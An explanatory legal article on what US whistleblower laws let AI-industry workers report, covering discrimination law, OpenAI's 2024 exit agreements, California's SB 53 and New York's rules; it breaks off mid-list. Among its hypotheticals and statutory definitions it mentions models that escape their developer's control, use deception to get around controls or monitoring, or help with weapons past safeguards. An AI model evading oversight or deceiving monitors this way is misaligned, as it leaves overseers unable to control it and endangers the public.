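# What AI Whistleblower Laws Let Workers Report: Catastrophic Danger, Discrimination and Rights Abuses

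## What makes a disclosure protected, and why does its subject matter?

Whistleblower laws are employment laws that forbid an employer to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Punishment includes dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats and blacklisting. A punished worker can usually sue or complain to a government agency to get money or the job back. These laws exist because people inside a company often learn of a problem long before any inspector does, and many will keep quiet if speaking up means losing their livelihood.

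Whistleblower laws protect only certain people, reporting certain subjects to certain recipients. Lawyers call the range of subjects a law's material scope, and in AI this is the part now in dispute. Some of the new laws for AI companies cover little beyond disasters that kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. Other laws, and some bills before the US Congress, cover any breach of federal law, including discrimination. If one engineer reports that a model could help build a weapon and a colleague reports that it marks down Black job applicants, the law may protect only one of them, and which one depends on the statute.

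### What a technology worker starts with

Employment in the United States is at will by default. Renwick (2012), in the New York appeals court judgment *Villarin v Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School*, gave the standard statement of the rule that, without a contract for a fixed term, either side may end the job for any reason or none. An engineer fired for embarrassing her company therefore has no claim unless an exception applies.

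Congress has protected whistleblowers industry by industry, in railways, food, airlines, nuclear power and finance, and by default no federal statute covers a private-sector worker, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. State statutes fill part of the gap. Judges fill a little more with a doctrine that bars dismissals contrary to "public policy", which Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count in 44 states. They add that courts have required the whistleblower to point to a specific statute that the employer broke. It is also hard to predict whether a given judge will apply the doctrine, so it gives little reassurance to someone still deciding whether to speak.

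Technology companies commonly require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid sharing confidential information, and sometimes non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when every fact in it is already public. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a whistleblower. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. One AI employee whom Wilson and colleagues quote knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

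Trade secret law adds a further limit. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a safety tester who discloses secret model results as evidence that a model is dangerous but thinks the model is lawful.

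The AI industry is unusual in how much of workers' pay a company can use as leverage against them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, cites self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at the AI company Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity (shares or rights that behave like shares). Employees of a private company can't sell that equity on a stock exchange and often have to wait for a sale the company arranges, so the company keeps its leverage even after they have earned the shares. Foreign staff have even more to lose, since their right to stay in the country may depend on the job.

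### The four tests

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. Protection depends on who makes the disclosure, what it is about, who receives it, and what the person making it believed.

A law's personal scope is *who* it protects. Nearly all laws cover employees, but only some cover contractors, former staff, unpaid advisers and outside "red-teamers", whom a company invites to attack its system to find flaws. Ganz and Koch want laws to cover all of these groups, arguing that some of the people best placed to notice a hazard are not on the payroll.

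*What* is the material scope, to which the next part of this section turns.

*To whom* has three possible answers: someone inside the company, a government body, or the public, usually through the press. American laws for private companies concentrate on the first two. International guidelines favour protecting public disclosure where the danger is urgent or grave, or where nobody has acted on earlier reports, but Ganz and Koch call this unprecedented in the United States and advise American drafters against trying it. (That overstates things for federal employees, whose own statute can cover disclosures to the press.)

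The test of what the worker believed is the most forgiving. The usual standard is reasonable cause to believe, under which a mistaken report can still qualify if a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed it. Ganz and Koch would compare the worker with someone of similar expertise, which matters when the facts are test results that few outsiders can read. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblower laws do not generally require workers to prove that anyone broke the law.

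Suppose a state protects employees who report a suspected breach of law to a government agency, if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Maya works for a software company, and her trials of its CV-screening model show that it rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men. She sends the results to the state's civil rights agency, and the company fires her. The law protects her because she passes all four of its tests. She would fail one of them, and the company could fire her, if she were a contractor, had sent the results to a newspaper, had acted on a rumour without seeing any results, or had reported a hazard that no law forbids.

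Even the first Maya must still connect her firing to her report, and her employer may argue that finding faults was simply her job. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech", and states protect them inconsistently. This gap matters in the AI industry because it employs people specifically to look for risks.

### Breach of law or danger to the public

Legislators define what a protected disclosure can be about in two main ways. Violation-based protection covers reports of a suspected breach of a law or rule. For example, California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers breaches of any federal, state or local law. Danger-based protection covers reports of a serious danger, whether or not any law forbids it. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) lists the usual wordings. Federal employees are protected when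 they disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", Illinois uses nearly the same phrase for its workers, and railway staff may report a "hazardous safety or security condition".

Each approach misses some cases. The Institute for Law and AI gives an example for violation-based protection. In its example, internal tests show that a model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release broke some law.

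Danger-based protection would help her, but a lot depends on how much danger the law requires. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt considers the case of an employee who reveals that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment in users and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this is plainly a substantial and specific danger to public health, but that the disclosure would probably fail the danger test in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. That test requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

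In contrast to the weapons case, a hiring model that marks down women, or a lending model that marks down applicants from mostly Black districts, seldom threatens anyone's health or safety but may well break the law. Under some statutes, it may do so without intent to discriminate, because the doctrine of disparate impact treats a rule's unequal effect on a protected group as discrimination in itself. So a worker who reports a biased system will usually be protected by a law that covers reports of violations, but not by one that covers only reports of danger.

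New York case law suggests that courts would not stretch "public health or safety" very far to cover bias. Before the state widened its private-sector statute in 2022, a worker had to show that the employer had broken a law and that the breach endangered public health and safety. Courts read the second requirement in its traditional sense, and New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing did not meet it. In *Villarin*, a school nurse said the school had fired her for reporting a pupil's suspected abuse to the state register. The school replied that danger to one child is not danger to the public. The judges let her case go ahead by three votes to two. The majority thought a threat to one person could be enough if it was the right kind of threat.

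The obstacle to a bias report is therefore probably the kind of harm, not the number of victims. A credit model that turns away thousands of creditworthy borrowers does economic harm, which on this reading is closer to the fraudulent billing than to the injured child. There are exceptions, such as a hospital triage tool that underestimates how ill Black patients are, but most hiring, lending and housing systems are not like that. Courts applying other statutes may read the words differently.

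Even a law that protects reports of legal violations may not cover reports of discrimination. Government Executive (2022) reported that John Stuart Edwards, a deputy director at the US Labor Department, told his supervisors that Black employees were losing out on vacancies because of their race, and that the department moved him to a non-supervisory post a few months later. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of violations of law, but the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' job disputes, ruled in 2022 that the Act does not extend to matters under Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. *Whistleblowing and EEO matters*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, explains that federal employees who report such discrimination must now rely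 on the retaliation rules in discrimination law, which have different procedures and protections.

Some writers, including Luskin, would also protect employees who report that their employer ignored its internal safety rules. Bullock and Arnold objected to a related idea in a draft report for California's governor, which seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful risks only where the company had violated its own policies. They argued that this would reward companies for having weak policies. Their objection is compatible with Luskin's proposal, since she would add a ground for protection and the draft would have imposed a condition on it. Her proposal probably still creates some of the same bad incentive, because employees of a company without internal safety rules would have nothing to report on this ground.

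### How the subject reached legislators

AI-specific whistleblower protection became a policy issue through a dispute about contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reporting that even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach of it.

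The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to one departing employee show how the mechanism worked. A cover letter told the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep "vested" units, meaning equity already earned. In the release, the employee gave up legal claims against the company, expressly including claims for whistleblowing, discrimination and retaliation. The employee also promised to keep the terms secret and to make no disparaging statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. In return for signing, the employee received nothing beyond the units already earned.

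The release did make an exception for giving information to state or federal agencies, and it named the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination. On paper, a former employee could report bias to the Commission but not to a newspaper. But another clause forbade disclosing any proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer, so a nervous signer without a lawyer might easily have concluded that it was safer to stay silent.

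Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI gave way within days of the Vox story, though the law that had allowed the arrangement did not change. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The company then told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

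On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The risks it lists range from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" through manipulation and misinformation to loss of control of autonomous systems and possibly human extinction, though people often remember it as a letter about extinction. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

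That argument is strong for loss of control but much weaker for inequality. Much of the inequality an AI system might entrench is already illegal discrimination, so a law that protects reports of violations can cover it. A worker worried about bias mostly needs the existing laws to cover her, while one worried about loss of control may need a new law.

The signatories asked companies for four things. First, companies should stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop withholding vested pay in retaliation. Second, they should give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Third, they should support a culture in which staff can also raise concerns in public, so long as trade secrets stay safe. Fourth, they should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have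 failed. This last request goes well beyond the protection American law usually gives private-sector workers. None of the four depends on the size of the harm, since the letter refers throughout to "risk-related" concerns.

On 1 July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about their complaint over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged, among other things, that staff needed the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. A month later Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the complaint and the open letter. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts and the number of employees who had sought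 permission to talk to federal authorities. His examples of what staff might need to report were rushed safety tests and "catastrophic harm"; he did not mention inequality. The bill he introduced in May 2025 nevertheless covers any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, while the danger test that California enacted the same year covers only catastrophes.

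## What could workers already report under general whistleblower and discrimination law?

General employment and discrimination laws protected many of the reports an AI worker might want to make before any legislature wrote a whistleblower rule for AI companies. These older laws still matter more than the new ones for anyone reporting bias. But they differ on easily missed details, such as whether a contractor counts as an employee and whether a worker must tell her boss before she tells the government.

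### California and New York

Most companies that develop the leading models have their headquarters in California, and the Institute for Law and AI ranks section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employee who suspects a breach of law can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The permitted recipients do not include newspapers. The report can concern a breach of any law, so a report that a hiring model screens out older applicants qualifies on the same terms as a report of tax fraud.

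Section 1102.5 applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which closes the "duty speech" gap for people whose job is testing models. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, or whose employer suspects they are about to report one. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Ganz and Koch recommend that other legislatures adopt the 90-day rule.

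The section still has large gaps. It does not cover dangers that break no law, and, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, it does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It also lets an employer act against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and test results from an unreleased model may well be trade secrets. The federal immunity for trade secrets disclosed to officials might protect the employee from a lawsuit, but it would not get her job back. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, so a large developer probably worries more about damages in a private suit.

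New York's general statute is wider in most respects. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects a worker who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes breaks any law, rule or regulation, or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The safety tester in the biological weapons example would have a good claim on the second ground. The statute also covers former employees and independent contractors who have no employees of their own. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the one exception among states that protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is also an exception.

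Unlike California, New York protects a worker who goes to a government body only if she has first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The statute lifts this requirement in five situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, when she reasonably fears that the supervisor would conceal the practice, and when she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Someone reporting a biased hiring model can seldom claim imminent danger, so she will usually have to speak to her manager first or show that another exception applies.

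A worker has two years to sue under section 740 and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted wilfully, punitive damages. It can also make the worker pay the employer's legal fees if her case had no basis. The law counts threats to report a worker or her family to the immigration authorities as retaliation, a useful protection in an industry with so many foreign staff.

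The two statutes also differ on whose wrongdoing counts. Section 740 covers practices "of the employer". If a company sells a biased screening tool and its customers use it to reject applicants, the seller can argue that any discrimination was the customers'. A worker who reported the tool could respond that New York also forbids aiding discrimination, so the sale itself might be unlawful, but a court would have to agree. Section 1102.5 contains no such phrase, and a California court has extended it to violations by third parties, according to JD Supra.

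### Cars, trains and aircraft

Some federal laws for particular industries protect workers who report a hazard even if it breaks no rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, receives complaints under these laws. The *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* protects railway staff who report hazards and, in a separate part, those who report violations. The part on hazards binds only the railway and its own officers and employees, but the part on violations also binds its contractors. An engineer at an outside firm that supplies track-inspection software is therefore more likely to be protected if she can name a regulation that somebody broke.

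The vehicle statute, set out in OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)*, binds manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships. It protects employees who tell their employer or the Secretary of Transportation about violations or "any motor vehicle defect". This may be the most useful of the industry laws for AI, because a self-driving system that fails to detect a cyclist may be defective whether or not a regulation mentions cyclists. The law could also cover some reports of bias, because a camera system that detects pedestrians with darker skin less reliably has a safety defect.

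Courts may still read "defect" narrowly. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a General Motors employee, holding that the statute protects reports about defects but not about problems with the process for checking quality on the assembly line. An AI safety worker's complaint is often about process too, such as that the company skipped a test or ignored its results, when nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous.

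The aviation statute covers less than these laws, though people sometimes group them together. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* protects information about a "violation or alleged violation" of an aviation safety rule or another federal law. Its wording doesn't cover an engineer who believes that an autopilot is unsafe even though it meets every standard. This limit probably matters less in aviation, where federal rules are so detailed that a serious hazard will often break one of them. Few such rules exist for AI models, so the same wording in an AI law would protect much less.

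### Discrimination law and the biased product

Discrimination statutes have their own rules against retaliation. Under Title VII, an employer may not punish a worker for taking part in a discrimination charge, investigation or hearing, or for opposing a practice the statute makes unlawful. The second protection, known as the opposition clause, can cover even an informal complaint to a manager, though courts generally require that the worker reasonably believed the practice was unlawful. Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) adds that federal discrimination law covers applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and that it applies to automated hiring decisions in every state, with no need for a separate AI statute.

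If a company uses a model to screen its own job applicants, Title VII protects a recruiter who tells her manager that the model discriminates, because she has opposed an employment practice.

Workers' protection is much less clear if the company builds the model and sells it. The phrase "unlawful employment practice" excludes most of the harm that a biased product can do. In *Wimmer v Suffolk County Police Department* (1999), a police officer said the department had dismissed him for reporting fellow officers' racist treatment of the public. A federal appeals court held that Title VII did not protect him, because discriminating against the public is not an employment practice. By the same reasoning, the opposition clause does not protect an engineer who objects that her company's facial recognition misidentifies Black suspects, or that its advertising system hides housing offers from some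 groups.

Hiring software is a harder case, because the customer's use of it is an employment practice. The clause covers opposition to "any" such practice, and two years after *Wimmer* the same court held in *McMenemy v City of Rochester* that an employer may not punish a worker for opposing another employer's unlawful practice. The seller itself may also be liable. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for other employers, and in 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. These rulings give an engineer at a hiring-software company a reasonable argument that Title VII covers her objection, but they don't settle the question, and she would want a lawyer's advice before relying on it.

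Other discrimination laws have wider retaliation rules for some kinds of bias. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids punishing anyone for opposing a practice that any part of the Act makes unlawful, and the Act covers shops, transport and public services as well as jobs. An employee punished for objecting that a customer-service system shuts out deaf users may therefore have a claim, even if a colleague punished for objecting to racial bias in the same system does not. Section 1981, a civil rights law dating from 1866, gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that it also forbids retaliation. It covers loans and sales as well as jobs, but only intentional discrimination, and few companies build biased models on purpose.

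### Colleagues, contracts and investors

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees in most private companies, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". It covers engineers who jointly complain that an AI tool scores their own performance unfairly. Protection is less certain when the complaint concerns other people. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians who, during a pay dispute with the television station Jefferson Standard, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and did not mention the dispute. Employees who publicly attack their company's AI product without tying the criticism to their own working conditions run a similar risk. The Act also excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, who in a technology company include many of the people with the most knowledge.

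California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars agreements that settle a discrimination claim from hiding the facts behind it. It also requires non-disparagement terms for employees to leave them free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Employees may speak to people outside government agencies, so a former employee can describe discrimination to a journalist. It is less clear whether "in the workplace" covers a biased product whose victims are customers. The Act does not address models that are dangerous but lawful.

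A worker can also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it about possible securities violations, which is why the OpenAI complaint of July 2024 went there. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, explains that the programme may cover even a private company if it has filed a Form D, the notice a company gives when it sells shares without a public offering. The firm's list of what workers might report includes safety concerns and gaps between a company's public statements and what its staff know.

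That list overstates what workers can report, because the report has to concern a breach of securities law. Releasing a biased model doesn't breach securities law, but telling investors that the model passed a bias audit it failed may do so. A worker would then be reporting the false statement, with the model's bias as evidence. Two statutes cover retaliation against these workers. Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff of public companies who report fraud internally, while the stronger remedies of the Dodd-Frank Act go only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission itself.

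### A lender's credit model

Financial services have a whistleblower rule that fits reports of bias unusually well. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 (12 U.S.C. § 5567) protects people who work on consumer financial products and report suspected violations of the laws that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces. Those laws include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics.

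Suppose Ruth builds models for an online lender that makes personal loans. In her tests, the lender's new credit model rejects 30 percent of Black applicants and 18 percent of white applicants with the same income and repayment history. Most of the gap comes from a variable that records how often an applicant has moved. A version without the variable predicts defaults almost as well. Ruth sends the results to the head of compliance and recommends switching to that version. Three weeks later, the lender fires her.

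She is a covered employee because she works on a consumer financial product. Her choice of recipient also qualifies, because section 5567 covers information given to the employer, the Bureau or any other government authority. The section expressly covers reports made in the ordinary course of an employee's duties, so she is not excluded because testing models was her job. It also binds companies that supply services to lenders, so she would probably have the same protection if she worked for the firm that sold the lender its model, which is an advantage over Title VII.

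Her claim then depends on whether she reasonably believed that the model broke the law. Nobody at the company intended to discriminate, so she would rely on disparate impact. The usual test is whether the practice affects groups unequally, then whether the lender has a business need for it, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. Ruth has evidence of an unequal effect and of a workable alternative, so her belief is easy to defend under the traditional reading of credit law.

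If she has a claim, she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. She needs to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The lender is then liable unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the department has not issued a final decision within 210 days, she can take the case to federal court.

Small changes in the facts or the law could remove this protection. If the lender made loans only to small businesses, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still apply, but section 5567 would not, because it covers only workers on consumer products. If Ruth's only complaint were that the model pushed poor borrowers into debts they would struggle to repay, she would need to identify a law prohibiting that. And if the law stopped treating unequal effects as discrimination, her report would no longer describe a violation.

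### When the underlying law changes

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its remaining disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. It also removed its guidance on automated hiring that year, according to Legal 500. In December the Justice Department repealed the rules that had applied disparate impact to organisations receiving its funding.

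An executive order cannot amend a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In November 2026, Legal 500 still described employers as liable for it, whether a human or an automated system made the decision. A worker who reports that her employer's hiring model has an unlawful disparate impact is therefore still protected against retaliation, but federal agencies are now unlikely to act on her report. She can still go to a state agency, and rejected applicants can still sue.

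Disparate-impact claims are less secure in credit law, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. Lenders and regulators have drawn the doctrine from the Act's history and from the regulation that implements it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in that regulation that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. If it does so, Ruth would be reporting something that the responsible agency considers lawful. Reasonable belief helps workers who get their facts wrong, but some courts have been much less forgiving of those who are mistaken about settled law. Courts could reject the Bureau's view, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, but an employee has to decide whether to risk her job before they rule.

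She could still report intentional discrimination, which no one proposes to make lawful, if she had evidence that the lender kept the variable because it stood in for race. If the loans were mortgages, she could also report a violation of the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. The Bureau does not enforce that Act, so section 5567 would not cover the report. Section 1102.5 would cover it if she worked in California, because it protects reports about violations of any federal or state statute. It would also cover a report that the lender broke California's own discrimination laws, even if federal law changed.

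A legislature can also widen what workers may report by creating new duties for companies. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful unequal effects, in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The law has no whistleblower clause, but it matters to whistleblowers because it would have made a careless failure to test for bias a violation in itself, before anyone could prove that the system had treated a particular applicant unlawfully.

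Colorado's duty was due to start in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators who wanted a lighter law failed to agree on a replacement and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Efforts to replace the duty continued in 2026. A Legal 500 summary from November 2026 of the places that protect workers from biased automated decisions lists Illinois, Connecticut, California, New Jersey, New York State and New York City, but not Colorado. The original duty is therefore probably not operating, though a worker there would need to check the version in force on the day she reported. If a lighter law only required companies to notify people that they were being judged by an automated system, she could report a missing notice under it, but would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law for the bias itself. Congress could also preempt state rules of this kind.

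Danger-based protection doesn't depend on AI laws in this way. New York workers would still be protected for reporting a substantial and specific danger if the state repealed all its AI laws. But this protection does little for Ruth, because her model doesn't threaten anyone's health.

### New York's call for reports

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report "dangerous" conduct in developing AI as well as potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her alert named no company. It directed workers to a secure portal on her office's website, where they can file without giving their names, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a news report on Fingerlakes1.com.

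The alert cites mostly safety and security laws, and none of the statutes it names is a discrimination law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a company that hides an incident before then is not breaking it. The alert also cites the SHIELD Act, which is New York's data security law, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the office has broad civil authority over privacy and other violations of law.

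Two months later the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) lists the unit's announced subjects as data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity, online safety and "other critical issues". The announcement includes the RAISE and SHIELD Acts and laws on companion chatbots, synthetic performers in advertising and intimate images shared without consent. Bias is again missing from the list. The office could still act on a report about a discriminatory model, since New York has strong discrimination laws and the alert invited information about any activity that may violate state or federal law. But a worker reading the alert could easily conclude that the office was not looking for such reports.

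The alert also did not change the law on retaliation, so a worker who uses the portal still relies on section 740, including its rule about telling a supervisor first. Someone who has found a serious and imminent danger can go straight to the attorney general. A worker reporting a biased hiring model usually has to tell her supervisor first, unless she can show that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing, or would cover it up. Filing anonymously makes it harder for the company to identify and punish her, but if it does identify her, her claim may depend on whether she first told her manager, which she was trying to avoid.

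## What can workers report under California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Most of it regulates the companies that train the largest AI models. A shorter part, now sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, protects some of their workers. Unlike section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, it protects them for reporting a danger that breaks no law, though few dangers qualify.

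SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. There are probably more now, because developers keep using more computing power. SB 53 does not protect an employee of a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model, because the company has not trained a model of that size.

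### Who can report, and what

Section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, limits most of the new protection to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for weapons knowledge clearly fits. Anyone in information security also fits on a broad reading, because one type of critical safety incident involves outsiders getting hold of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the courts may have to decide who is covered. Salespeople and engineers on hiring products probably aren't, and neither are contractors, unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

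Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. She can also report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. In both cases, she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the violation or danger.

SB 53's rules for developers are mostly about transparency. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company skips a test that its framework promised, its employees can now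 report a breach of law. But the company writes its own framework, so employees have less to report if it promises less.

The danger clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

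- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information available in similar form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition also leaves out cyberattacks of any scale that a model carries out on a human's orders.

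SB 53 fills the gap that section 1102.5 left for the safety tester in the biological weapons example. She must be a covered employee, and she should be ready to explain why the model's help goes beyond what a good library offers. She would lose this protection if her worry were about lawful work for a federal agency. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to that exclusion and points out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.

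### Forty-nine deaths, or three hundred separate ones

"More than 50" means at least 51 victims. Deaths and serious injuries probably count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would qualify. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and could release chlorine inside a remote factory. A covered employee who warns the attorney general can use the danger clause if 51 people work there, but not if 49 do.

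In most real cases the number of casualties will be harder to predict, which helps the worker. The definition requires a material risk of more than 50 casualties, so she doesn't have to show that a toll that high is likely. If her best estimate is 40 deaths but the toll could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 200, she has good reason to believe the risk qualifies. The threshold matters most when something limits the number of possible victims, as in the factory.

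The legal test is reasonable cause to believe. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated it in telling the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the test may well feel that way to an engineer without a lawyer, and the Institute for Law & AI also expects the threshold to deter people.

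The single-incident rule excludes far more cases than the casualty threshold does. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 300 deaths over two years, in 300 separate conversations. The total is six times the threshold, but no single incident comes near it. An employee could argue that the release of a faulty version was the incident and that it led to all the deaths. A court might accept this if people died the day an update went out, but the argument would be much harder to make after two years. She would also have to show that the chatbot did one of the three things listed in the law.

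The risk of a billion-dollar property loss can count as catastrophic on its own, but section 1107.1 protects a report only if the risk creates a danger to public health or safety. An escaped model that could steal $2 billion from banks would be a catastrophic risk, but it would not obviously endanger anyone's health. A California court could find no such danger, as New York's highest court did in a case about fraudulent billing. An employee would be safer reporting such a theft as a suspected crime under section 1102.5.

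### Does someone have to get hurt first?

Critics and supporters of SB 53 disagree about whether it protects warnings or only reports of harm that has already happened. The disagreement comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
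- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

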